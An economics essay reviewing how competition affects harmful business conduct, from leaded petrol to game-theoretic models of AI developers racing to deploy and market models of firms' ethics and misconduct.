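Ethyl suspended sales while a panel of experts studied 252 workers in Ohio. After seven months the panel found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer use might reveal damage and asked for government studies to continue. Rosner and Markowitz found that the government never continued the studies, and that Ethyl and its scientists did the later research.

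Henderson was right. From 1930 to 1976, about 90 percent of American petrol contained lead. Many of the people who breathed the lead had never bought petrol, and children were especially vulnerable. In the mid-1970s, children under six had an average of 16.5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. By 1996, after the US had phased out leaded petrol, the average was 3.6. Type Investigations (2000) cites an official estimate from 1985 that lead-related heart disease had killed as many as 5,000 Americans a year before the phase-out. A motorist who paid more for an alcohol blend would still have breathed everyone else's lead, so even well-informed drivers had little reason to switch.

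Regulation brought the change. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in several other exhaust pollutants. Carmakers met this requirement with catalytic converters, but lead ruins them. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages. Ethyl sued and won at first, but lost in 1976 when the full appeals court reheard the case. Petrol contained an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon in 1973, and the limit fell to 0.1 grams in 1986. A ban on leaded fuel for road vehicles followed in 1996. That year, Kovarik reports, the World Bank estimated that removing lead would save more than ten times as much in health care as it cost. By that estimate, leaded petrol was a harmful practice in the sense used here.

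Competition helps explain why the companies hurried leaded petrol onto the market, but it explains less of what happened over the next fifty years. For decades the lead industry paid for most of the research into its own product, which firms that were barely breaking even could hardly have afforded.

### Rare disasters

Leaded petrol did harm every day, yet people took decades to see how much. Rare accidents can be even harder to learn from, because about nine in ten careless firms in the earlier example go a decade without one.

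Suppose an investor thinks a firm is equally likely to be careful or careless. After ten years without an accident, she should still put the chance that it is careless at about 47 percent, so the clean record is very weak evidence that the firm is careful. Meanwhile, a careless firm saves money, which makes it look better run than a careful one.

Watching a whole industry reveals more, but slowly.

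| Years | Chance that one careless firm has had no accident | Chance that none of ten careless firms has had one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 30 | 74% | 5% |

A careful firm may not last that long. Suppose ten careless rivals have pushed prices down to 8 million and the careful firm has 10 million in reserve. It loses 2 million a year, so its money runs out after five years. There is about a 60 percent chance that none of its rivals has had an accident by then.

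If accidents do limited harm, the industry can still learn from them. A careless firm eventually has one, and others go back to the careful method. But if a single accident does vast and permanent harm, closing the firm that caused it prevents only the next one. Careful firms may not even benefit, because if the disaster destroys their customers or turns the public against the whole industry, they lose as much as everyone else. Wildavsky's advice to build, test and correct mistakes, which Rinehart applies to AI, assumes that people can still correct a mistake after discovering it.

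Near misses could provide an earlier warning. If a careless firm had a hundred near misses for every disaster, it would have about one near miss a year, and its competitors could learn from these long before a disaster happened. This works only if near misses have the same causes as disasters and firms report them even though they might lose customers by doing so.

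## Models of AI developers racing to deploy

In most of the examples so far, a careless firm beats its rivals because its costs are lower. Skipping tests also lets a firm launch sooner, and being first may be worth far more than the money saved on testing. The first example treated this first-mover advantage as a fixed sum, but in a race it depends on what rivals do. A firm that launches first takes customers from those that launch later, so if every firm launches a year early, none of them gains an advantage.

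A race can also harm a careful firm faster than price competition does. Under price competition, a careful firm with higher costs can keep operating while its reserves last, but in a race, it might lose the market permanently after a delay of a few months. Models of AI races differ mainly in the size of the prize for being first, how much one developer's delay reduces the danger, and how much of the harm that developer bears.

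### Cutting safety to win

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model several teams trying to build the first transformative AI system. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system avoids causing a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets nothing. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing to a rival.

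Suppose one of two teams is ahead by 0.2, both know it, and both care only about winning (*e* = 1). If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its rival could win by choosing just under 0.3. The rival would accept the resulting 70 percent chance of disaster because losing is worth nothing to it. To be sure of winning, the leader must lower its safety level to 0.2, so that the rival would lose even with no safety at all. The chance of disaster is then 80 percent. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the teams minded losing half as much (*e* = 0.5), the chance of disaster would fall to 60 percent.

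Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, and that each capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With *e* still at 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If everyone can see the capabilities, the leader is ahead by one third on average, and the average chance of disaster rises to 67 percent. Two teams that know they are equally capable can each win by cutting safety slightly more than the other, so they keep cutting until none is left. A team with a large lead can take more care, but not enough to offset the added risk from close races.

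This result depends on the details of the race. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) reports that later work by Emery-Xu and others usually found that revealing capabilities lowers the risk instead. The exception was a fierce race in which cutting corners almost guaranteed victory.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also assumed that every gain in safety costs the same amount of speed. Jensen and colleagues let this trade-off vary. In their model, developers buy computing power and divide it between performance, which improves their chance of winning, and safety. The odds that a developer avoids causing a disaster are

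*A* × *X*^*α* / *p*^*θ*

Here *X* is the computing power a developer spends on safety, *p* is its performance, and *A* and *α* determine how much safety that computing power produces. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as it performs better. Suppose that safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power spent on them. A developer that quadruples the computing power it spends on each then doubles its performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster rise by 41 percent if *θ* is 0.5 but fall by 29 percent if *θ* is 1.5. Cheaper computing power therefore makes a race between equal developers safer in the first case and more dangerous in the second.

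A government could instead subsidise one developer so heavily that its rivals had little chance, so that developer could be careful and still win. A smaller subsidy can make the outcome less safe, even if it goes to a developer that is somewhat more cautious than the others. The benefit of a heavy subsidy also depends on the prize being fixed in size. If better performance kept increasing the prize, a developer with no serious rival might still spend its cheap computing power on performance rather than safety.

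### Releasing now or testing first

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study the choice between releasing a product now and testing it first. In their model, two firms each have a new AI technology that may be unsafe. A safe product earns a profit and benefits customers. An unsafe one causes a catastrophe as soon as it is released. The firm then pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product, so it does no further damage.

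A firm that waits one period can test its product. The test never identifies a safe product as unsafe, but it may miss an unsafe one. If its rival has already released, the firm can also learn from the outcome of that release, because the two technologies may share faults. The disadvantage of waiting is that if both products turn out to be safe, the firm that released first keeps more than half of the market.

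In an invented example, each product has a 20 percent chance of being unsafe. A safe product earns 100 million per period if it has the market to itself, and an unsafe one costs the firm 470 million. A firm that releases immediately can expect 80 million in profit and 94 million in liability, a net loss of 14 million in the first period. If the test is perfect, the firms learn nothing extra by releasing early, so two firms acting together would both wait.

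Suppose the two firms now compete, and the first to release keeps 70 percent of the market. Their technologies are identical, so either both are safe or neither is. The table shows one firm's expected earnings over the two periods.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Firm releases now | 33 million | 42 million |
| Firm waits | 24 million | 40 million |

Each firm expects to earn more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. Both therefore release, and each expects 33 million instead of the 40 million it would have earned if both had waited. This is a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safeguards because its rival may do so.

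The outcome depends on how the gain from going first compares with the 14 million loss. The gain is

(probability that both products are safe) × (first firm's market share − ½) × 100 million

Both firms release if the gain is more than 14 million, and both wait if it is less than 7 million. Between those figures, a firm does best by copying its rival. It would lose by releasing alone, but when both release, they split the market and each bears only 7 million of the loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

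| First firm's market share | Gain if the technologies are unrelated | Gain if they are identical |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6.4 million: both wait | 8 million: fear of missing out |
| 70% | 12.8 million: fear of missing out | 16 million: both release |
| 80% | 19.2 million: both release | 24 million: both release |

When two firms fear missing out, both will wait if they trust each other to wait, and neither has a reason to cheat. But if each expects the other to launch, both will launch. A rumour about a rival's release date could therefore start a race that neither firm wants. A race to the bottom can happen under a much wider range of conditions when such cases are included.

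The table also shows why similar technologies make the race worse. Going first matters most when the rival's product is also safe, because a rival with an unsafe product never enters the market. The chance that both products are safe is 64 percent with unrelated technologies and 80 percent with identical ones, even though each product is equally likely to be unsafe in both cases. Choi and colleagues consider this relevant to AI because many applications rely on a few similar models.

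### When firms wait for each other

Real tests miss faults, so an early release can reveal something about a product that testing would not. If the firms' technologies are similar, it also reveals something about the rival's product. Each firm may then hope that the other will take the risk of releasing first. As a result, only one firm releases at once, or neither does, even though they might earn more in total if both did. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry.

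Which of these problems arises depends on the danger and the prize. They worked out the details for a liability equal to one period's profit, which makes early release unprofitable in the first period only if the product is more likely to be unsafe than safe. They found three regimes:

- **Race to the bottom.** This occurs when the danger is at the lower end of that range and the prize is large. If the chance that a product is unsafe is 60 percent, the first firm must keep more than 75 percent of the market.
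- **Insufficient entry.** If the danger is greater or the prize smaller, firms may hold back in the hope of learning from each other.
- **No distortion.** Above a danger of about 73 percent, nobody releases early, whether the firms compete or act together.

In the first two regimes, the problem appears only for some combinations of test accuracy and similarity. More accurate tests don't steadily reduce the risk of a race. They make early release less useful as an experiment, so firms acting together have more reason to wait, but a competing firm can still gain market share by releasing first.

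Insufficient entry may even be good for the public. Entry is insufficient here if it is too low to maximize the firms' joint profit, which leaves out harm they don't pay for. If a catastrophe would be bad enough and both periods count equally, society is better off when neither firm releases before testing.

### The right liability can still leave a race

A firm that considers releasing a product ignores the harm it won't pay for, but it also ignores the benefit to customers beyond what they pay. Choi and colleagues show that the two omissions cancel out when

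*L* = *D* × *B* / (*B* + *C*)

Here *L* is the firm's liability, *D* is the total harm from a catastrophe, *B* is the firm's profit from a safe product, and *C* is the customers' benefit. Setting *B* to 1 simplifies the condition to *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*).

Suppose a safe product earns the firm 100 million and benefits customers by 300 million, while a catastrophe would do 1.88 billion of harm. The firm should then pay 470 million if a catastrophe occurs, which is an internalised share of 25 percent of the harm. With no competitors and a perfect test, the firm would release at once if the chance that its product was unsafe was below 17.5 percent, which is also the best threshold for society. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would release at once only if that chance was below about 5 percent. At a 10 percent chance, it would therefore delay the product, even though immediate release would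 bring society an expected net gain of 172 million.

But liability was also 470 million in the race above, where both firms released a product that they and society would have preferred to test first. Although that liability was correct and the firms would have been better off if both had waited, each still had its own reason to go first. In that example, a liability above 560 million, or about 30 percent of the harm, would make waiting the better choice for each firm whatever its rival did. It would also make a firm without competitors delay some products that society would want immediately. Choi and colleagues suggest combining liability with measures that reduce the first-mover advantage or encourage more varied technologies. They support direct regulation where those measures are not enough.

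In these models, a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm. That assumption suits a chatbot on the developer's own servers better than an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The racing models also leave out how much firms spend on making their products safe in the first place.

### Deploying at an expected loss

The firms in that model lose nothing when a rival's product fails. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) instead considers a catastrophe that hurts every developer equally, whoever causes it. In the model, this shared harm has no effect on the decision to deploy.

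Suppose deploying a system costs a developer 10 billion, and there is a 90 percent chance that the system is safe and earns 40 billion. If it is unsafe, every developer loses 500 billion. Deploying therefore brings in an expected 36 billion but costs 10 billion and adds an expected catastrophe loss of 50 billion, for a net expected loss of 24 billion. If the developer waits and a rival deploys an equally risky system, it earns nothing and still expects to lose 50 billion, so it deploys.

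The expected loss from the catastrophe is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison. If the catastrophe were twice as bad, deploying would still be better by 26 billion. The developer deploys whenever a safe system is worth more than about 11 billion, but it can expect to make money only if a safe system is worth more than about 67 billion. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling the harm raises the upper limit to about 122 billion and does not change the lower limit.

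A developer that thinks its own system is safer than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it believes the rival's system has only an 85 percent chance of being safe. It then expects to lose 75 billion if it waits and 60 billion if it deploys a commercially worthless system, so it would rather deploy. Going first does reduce the danger if the belief is correct, but two developers can each believe that their own system is the safer one.

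Tan considers two remedies. One is to charge whoever deploys an unsafe system an extra penalty of twice the catastrophe's cost to one developer, here 1 trillion. Tan accepts that no company could set aside that much, but argues that a smaller penalty would still help. The other is to give the loser a share of the prize, which would have to be about 45 percent in this example. Both figures count only the two developers' gains and losses. They leave out customers' gains, which Choi and colleagues' condition includes, and harm to outsiders.

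All this assumes that if one developer waits, the other will deploy. If both could wait, neither would lose anything. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modelled the choice developers face before a race starts. They found that mutual restraint can last if the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the advantage of being first. Tan replies that once a race is under way, a developer has to expect its rival to keep racing.

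### Keeping pace with safety

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change their development speed at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than capabilities can. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. A firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's does.

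Suppose each firm's profit would grow by 10 percent a year if both raced, and by 5 percent if both kept pace with safety. If racing carries a constant hazard of more than 5 percent a year, both firms do better at the slower pace. Each might still be tempted to pull ahead, so a shared interest in going slowly does not always prevent a race.

Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race if the hazard is low enough. If the hazard is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm would rather pause until safety research or its rival catches up. At intermediate hazard levels, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what the firms expect of each other. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Patient firms also sustain it more easily, because a disaster destroys future profits.

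This contradicts Tan's claim that the size of a catastrophe makes no difference. In Tan's model, a developer that waits does not change the danger, because its rival deploys instead. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm sets the level of danger and can lower it by pausing. Its rival may use the pause to catch up, but the rival also has profits to protect. A threat to resume racing can also keep both firms slow.

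Pacing is harder when progress is hidden. A firm that keeps new capabilities secret until release can build a longer lead before its rival responds, which makes breaking away more profitable. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowledge of capabilities could make a race more dangerous, but the teams in their model chose a safety level once and could not react afterwards. Openness is more useful when firms can still slow down or retaliate.

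### How much faster is a race?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the effect of racing. In the model, three developers each decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their AI more capable. The race runs from the first AI system that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. A slower race gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate. A catastrophe caused by any developer ruins all three.

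In Gan's model, racing developers finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculated how valuable being first would have to be for them to do so.

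The common rule would cut capability research from 50 percent of computing power to 0.06 percent, which is almost a pause. If the rule could delay the finish by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 percent.

Two forces make developers race in this model. Each one counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds, because the other two bear the rest. Each also wants a commercial prize that it is more likely to win by finishing early. A developer accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard (roughly, the monthly chances of catastrophe added together) by at least

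*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N* is the number of developers, *r* is the monthly interest rate, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers, an interest rate of 0.25 percent a month, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of one half, the sum is about 8.3 percent, of which the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points. Under a rule that applied to all developers, a reduction of 0.25 percent would justify the delay.

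The two forces multiply each other, so the contest's share of the danger depends on which force Gan removes first and is not always nine tenths.

| | Catastrophe probability set at 75% | Set at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe probability under a common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Share of the gap due to the contest, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Share due to the contest, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
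| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

With the lower input, the shared hazard explains more of the gap on average than the contest does. If the input is below about 12 percent, the model no longer fits the assumed speed, because developers would use more than half their computing power for capability research even without a prize. The surveys of AI researchers cited in Gan's paper give typical estimates of 5 to 10 percent, but they do not assume a race at full speed, so the figure for such a race should be higher.

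In Gan's main case, each developer races harder when there are more developers. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) likewise find that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts them towards speed.

### Open research, lone restraint and the White House Accord

Complete openness would end the race in Gan's model. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, nobody could get ahead, and each developer's research would add as much danger to its rivals' systems as to its own. Developers would then slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, a developer can publish late or keep some of its research private, and foreign rivals can read what it publishes. The model also considers only the danger of losing control over AI, so it leaves out criminals who might misuse published research.

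Restraint by one developer does much less than a rule for everyone. If one developer cut its research to the level of the common rule, the other two would cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule. The rivals don't speed up in response because the prize is large compared with what each developer would keep anyway. If the prize were smaller, they might respond to slight restraint by speeding up.

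In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan predicts that it will not slow the race, because it sets no limit on speed and each developer still gains as much from hurrying. But if the audits led every developer to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. Developers would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 percent, offsetting part of the benefit. With the same safety effort and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4 percent. Gan doesn't model how well the audits would work, or whether they might help developers trust each other, which matters in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

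### What has to be true for a race to the bottom

In these models, a developer hurries only if the prize for being first outweighs what it expects to lose by hurrying. The prize is probably the easiest quantity in the models to measure, because researchers can track how many customers leave when a rival releases a better AI model. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect a large prize. Early users supply data that improves the product, a developer's best AI models help it build the next ones, and customers who have organised their work around one assistant are reluctant to switch. Choi and colleagues also cite Hagiu and Wright, who find that the data advantage is weaker when rivals can get the same data or when more data soon stops helping. Gan calculates the prize from an assumed race speed, so the figure is not evidence that the prize is large.

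Researchers can also run the same tests on different developers' models to measure how much their faults overlap. Comparing the results with faults that users discover later would show how much the tests miss. This works for faults such as wrong medical advice or deleted files, but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

One developer's delay does not reduce the hazard in Tan's model and reduces it by up to a third in Gan's. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm can remove the hazard by pausing for long enough, if its rival pauses too. No one can directly observe how much a delay would reduce the hazard. The reduction depends on how close the rivals are and whether they would use the pause to overtake, so a developer far ahead of the others has less excuse for hurrying than one that is level with them.

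The last condition is that developers pay for too little of the harm they cause to outweigh the prize. Court awards and insurance premiums give some idea of what they pay for ordinary accidents, but in a catastrophe a company can pay no more than it owns. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, a developer with assets of 300 million could not pay even the 470 million that would align its interests with society's. Whatever damages a court ordered, the developer would expect to make money by releasing a product with a 20 percent chance of causing 1.88 billion of harm.

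## The case that competition leaves most firms' ethics unchanged

*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) argues that the amount of competition often has no effect on firms' ethics, although both sides so far assume that it matters a great deal. In the paper's model, stronger competition makes a firm lose more customers when it behaves well, but also makes each lost customer worth less. Under certain conditions, the two effects cancel exactly.

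### The replacement excuse

People who use the replacement excuse argue that refusing to do harm is pointless because a competitor will do it anyway. A doctor who prescribes opioids too freely may argue that a patient she turned away would get them from someone else. Arms dealers make the same argument about selling to dictators.

For someone who cares only about consequences, the reasoning is sound if the prediction is true. Suppose 100 patients ask a doctor for pills that will harm them, and she earns $50 from each. If they would all go to another clinic, refusing costs her $5,000 and protects nobody. If 30 would give up instead, refusing protects those 30, and she has to decide whether that is worth $5,000. The reasoning doesn't apply to a doctor who thinks that writing such a prescription is wrong in itself.

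The excuse also works only if good behaviour drives customers away. Dewatripont and Tirole give three reasons why it might. The harm may fall on people other than the customer, as when an official takes a bribe. Customers may want something now that they will regret later, such as opioids. Or the seller may have misled them about the product.

### How the two effects cancel

In this model, a firm's owner cares about both profit and harm, and chooses a price and a standard of conduct. As an example with invented figures, suppose a company sells an image generator to customers who prefer a weaker filter. The owner would give up 20 cents to prevent a dollar of harm, and the filter costs nothing to run. The table compares three filters with no filter, in dollars per customer per year.

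| Filter | Harm avoided | Value of this to the owner | Price cut needed to keep customers | Owner's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 40 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium | 65 | 13 | 8 | 5 |
| Strict | 75 | 15 | 12 | 3 |

The owner does best with the medium filter, however many rivals there are. As long as the company can afford the price cut, no customer leaves, so nobody gets a more harmful product from a rival instead. In general, the owner chooses the standard at which

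*α* × *W*′ = *c*′ + *φ*′

Here *W*′ is the harm that a slightly higher standard would prevent, *c*′ is the cost it would add, and *φ*′ is the price cut that would keep customers from leaving. The weight *α*, here 0.2, is how much the owner cares about a dollar of harm. Every term is an amount per customer, so the number of customers cancels.

The company could also keep its price and let some customers leave. Suppose a slightly stricter filter makes the product worth $1 less to customers. Under weak competition, 2.5 percent of them leave, and the company loses $40 in profit on each. Under strong competition, 25 percent leave, but the company loses only $4 on each. Either way, it loses $100 for every 100 customers it had. The losses are equal because a firm raises its price until charging another dollar would lose as much profit from customers who leave as it would gain from those who stay.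 If rivals use the company's old filter, the customers who leave do as much harm as before.

How careful a company is therefore depends more on the people involved than on the number of competitors. An owner with a weight of 0.5 would choose the strict filter, and one with a weight of zero would choose none. Employees and investors also matter if they accept lower pay or returns from a more careful company, because that makes care cheaper. Shleifer's shoemaker, by contrast, gives up his principles as he gets poorer. Much of the disagreement between the two theories is about whether people care less about harm when they earn less.

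The result doesn't show that firms behave well. Ponthière and Stevens (2024) point out in *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* that the result gives no reason to think markets do better than other institutions. If owners and customers don't care about harm, a monopoly and a competitive industry can be equally bad.

### When competition does change conduct

This cancellation happens only if prices can fall, and in some health systems regulators set doctors' fees. If a regulator fixed the image generator's price so that the company always made $40 per customer, stronger competition would raise the cost of the slightly stricter filter from $100 to $1,000 per 100 customers. Companies could attract customers only by weakening their filters. Dewatripont and Tirole find that in this situation, more competition and a higher fixed price both make conduct worse. Both would improve conduct if customers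 preferred stricter filters.

It also matters what customers can see. Baland and Ferroni (2026), in *Do market forces erode moral actions?*, assume that customers know only how an industry behaves on average. With *n* firms, each firm's conduct changes that average by only 1/*n* as much as its own, and the condition becomes

*α* × *W*′ = *c*′ + *φ*′ / *n*

A firm that does what customers prefer shares the reward with its rivals, so more competition weakens its incentive to do so. Competition therefore makes conduct worse when customers value good behaviour, as in Akerlof's market for used cars, and better when they prefer bad behaviour.

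The most important exception is firms with unusually high standards. Suppose the image generator costs $100 a year per customer to run, and a rival with no filter charges $104. An owner with a weight of 0.5 wants the strict filter, but customers who see no other difference between the products would then pay only $92, so the company would lose $8 per customer. With the light filter, it could charge $100 and break even. If the rival cut its price to $101, the company would lose money with the light filter too.

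A non-profit faces the same problem, because it already sells at cost. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when customers prefer misconduct and competition is intense enough, every firm's conduct approaches that of the least ethical profit-making firm. If an industry had only non-profits, all of them would choose the best conduct for society, but a single profit-making competitor could lower their conduct to its level. As evidence, Dewatripont and Tirole cite a study of American hospitals by Arnould and colleagues, which found that non-profits facing more competition from profit-making hospitals tied managers' pay and jobs more closely to financial results.

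Ponthière and Stevens show that an owner's principles can lose their influence on a firm's conduct even when customers value good conduct. A firm that can barely break even has to give its own values less weight. As competition increases, that weight can shrink until the firm's conduct depends only on what customers will pay for.

### Safety-minded AI companies

Dewatripont and Tirole don't discuss AI, so applying their model to it is an inference. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Anthropic's founders made safety its stated purpose. If the model fits such companies, more competition gives them no reason to lower their standards as long as they can keep those standards and stay profitable. Once keeping them would cause losses, the conduct of the least careful serious rival limits how careful they can be.

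A developer that spends more than it earns depends on its investors. Dewatripont and Tirole's model leaves out investors who will cover losses for ethical reasons. A developer with such investors could keep its ethical standards for longer than the model implies, but one whose investors mainly want a return may have to compromise even sooner.

Competition should put the least pressure on developers to cut precautions that customers want. A software company will pay for a coding agent that doesn't delete its files. It has less reason to pay for tests of whether the agent could help someone attack strangers, and it may not want to wait for them. A safety-minded developer could therefore keep improving reliability while cutting back on precautions that protect outsiders.

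The reasoning behind the replacement excuse can also lead a company to compete harder, since winning a customer from a less ethical rival prevents harm. In the image-generator example, moving a customer from an unfiltered product to one with the strict filter prevents $75 of harm, so an owner who gives harm a weight of 0.5 would give up as much as $37.50 to win that customer. Dewatripont and Tirole find that when most of its rivals are unethical, an ethical firm may cut its price so far that it ends up with a larger market share than they have. Someone could defend founding a safety-minded AI developer this way, but the model leaves out the possibility that a new developer makes the others hurry.

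Dewatripont and Tirole would make firms' conduct more visible and change how firms are run, rather than weaken competition. They mention the benefit corporation, a legal form that protects managers who give up some profit to pursue a stated social goal. This protection doesn't help a company that has no profits to give up.

### Hidden misconduct

Some misconduct works only if customers don't know about it. *Competition and Misconduct* (Thanassoulis, 2023) studies this hidden misconduct, mainly in finance, where it has occurred in both crowded and concentrated markets. More than 6,600 firms were active in the British market for payment protection insurance in 2008, and misselling in that market led to fines of tens of billions of pounds. In contrast, only 7 to 18 banks set LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate at the center of another scandal.

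In his model, firms set their prices, customers choose between them, and each firm then secretly decides how much to cheat. Cheating brings in extra money but troubles the owner's conscience and raises the chance of a fine, which takes a share of the firm's profit. When a firm loses customers, all three effects shrink by the same proportion, so a new competitor doesn't change how much the firm cheats unless prices change.

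Prices matter because a firm with a larger profit margin has more to lose from a fine. Suppose the owner's conscience cancels half the value of every dollar gained by cheating. Each extra dollar of cheating per customer also adds one percentage point to the chance of losing all the firm's profit. If an honest sale earns *m* dollars, the owner does best by gaining

(50 − *m*) / 2

dollars per customer from cheating. That is $5 when *m* is 40 and $20 when *m* is 10. Above 50, the owner doesn't cheat. Klein and Leffler's price premium keeps sellers honest in a similar way.

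New competitors usually reduce margins, but not always. In what Thanassoulis calls a mass market, such as financial advice, customers see little difference between firms, so firms respond to a new rival by cutting prices. In a niche market, such as credit cards, enough customers strongly prefer one firm's product that the firm earns more by raising its price and selling only to them. More competition therefore increases cheating in a mass market and reduces it in a niche market.

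The kind of moral choice also matters. Thanassoulis cites psychological research suggesting that people weigh the consequences of some wrongs but recoil from others by instinct. He guesses that misselling belongs to the first kind and money laundering to the second. An instinctive aversion is just as strong whether the wrong affects ten customers or ten million.

| Type of wrong and market | Few firms | Many small firms |
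|---|---|---|
| Weighed by its consequences, mass market | No misconduct | Misconduct |
| Weighed by its consequences, niche market | Misconduct | No misconduct |
| Avoided by instinct, mass market | No misconduct | No misconduct |
| Avoided by instinct, niche market | Misconduct | No misconduct |

When owners instinctively avoid a wrong, a market with many small firms is safest, because no firm can gain enough from the wrong to overcome its owner's aversion. With an intermediate number of firms, the same market can settle into either honesty or widespread misconduct. No misconduct occurs in any of these markets if it would be very harmful and enough customers anticipate it, because those customers distrust low prices.

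Dewatripont and Tirole reach a similar conclusion about owners who care about the act itself and not its scale. These owners behave better if more competitors leave each firm with fewer sales, and worse if competition makes each firm sell more.

Thanassoulis also finds that one firm's ethics can improve its rival's conduct. If one of two firms in a mass market becomes more ethical, it cheats less and raises its price. Its rival can then raise its own price, so the rival has more to lose from a fine and cheats less too. This supports Anthropic's idea of a race to the top, although here the rival improves because price competition is weaker, not because customers reward good conduct.

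Thanassoulis cites research finding that people react most strongly to direct physical harm. Releasing an AI model with a small chance of injuring strangers seems closer to misselling than to that kind of harm. Professional ethics training might make developers more instinctively averse to such releases, but Thanassoulis expects it to help most in mass markets with many small firms. He expects little benefit, and possibly harm, when there are only a few firms, as in frontier AI.

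### Races, free products and catastrophes

None of these models includes a prize for being first, but stronger competition can shrink that prize too. In the earlier example of two firms with identical technologies, going first was worth 16 million because it secured 70 percent of a market that earned 100 million per period. If price competition after the launch cut that profit to 40 million, going first would be worth 6.4 million, and both firms would delay their launches to test. But a firm may want to launch first to escape price competition, by getting customers who will find it hard to leave. In that case, more rivals can make the race fiercer without shrinking the prize, so the two effects no longer cancel.

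A company cannot cut the price of a chatbot that is already free. If it earns a fixed amount of advertising revenue per user, it is like the doctor with a regulated fee. More competition would then weaken safeguards that users find annoying and strengthen those they want. The cancellation is more plausible for business customers who pay for what they use, since a developer can offer them a discount to make up for a stricter safeguard.

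Catastrophic harm raises further problems for the model, which assumes that the cost of care and the harm both grow with sales. Testing an AI system for dangerous abilities costs about the same however many people use it. If the tests cost $50 million, that is 50 cents per customer for a developer with 100 million customers and $10 for one with 5 million. If the harm is proportional to sales, the smaller developer has less reason to pay for the tests. But the harm from a catastrophe may not depend on sales either. An owner who cares about it would then weigh a fixed cost against a fixed harm, and the number of customers would again not affect the choice, though the company would still need to raise the $50 million.

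The excuse that a rival would do the same harm anyway is weaker for AI catastrophes than for opioids. A patient takes the same pills whoever prescribes them, but two AI systems can each cause a disaster. If each has a 10 percent chance of doing so and their faults are unrelated, the chance of at least one disaster is 19 percent. Holding one system back reduces that to 10 percent, even if all its customers go to the rival. If the two systems share the same faults, holding one back may not reduce the risk at all.

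Competition could increase the danger even if it left every developer's standards unchanged, because it could increase the number of developers. If each developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and these risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is about 3 percent with three developers and nearly 10 percent with ten.

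## Whether fewer competitors would mean safer products

If every developer brings its own risk of catastrophe, an industry with fewer developers may be safer. Economists have an older argument for the same conclusion about ordinary harms such as pollution. A firm with few rivals charges more and therefore sells less, so it also pollutes less.

### Two prices that are wrong

When a monopoly pollutes, two pricing errors partly cancel, as James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969). Leaving out the harm to other people makes the price too low, so customers buy too much, while market power lets the seller charge more than the product costs to make, so they buy too little.

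Suppose customers buy *Q* units when the price is 100 − *Q*, and each unit costs 20 to make. Competing firms cut the price to 20 and sell 80 units. A monopolist earns (80 − *Q*) × *Q*, which is highest at 40 units and a price of 60. If each unit also causes 30 of harm to outsiders, its full cost is 50. The best output for society is then 50 units, because the fiftieth is worth 50 to its buyer.

Under competition, firms make 30 units too many. The first of these does almost no net damage and the last does 30, so the total loss is ½ × 30 × 30, or 450. The monopolist makes 10 units too few, for a loss of ½ × 10 × 10, or 50. Compared with competition, customers lose 2,400 under the monopolist, but the firm gains 1,600 and outsiders suffer 1,200 less harm, so society as a whole is 400 better off.

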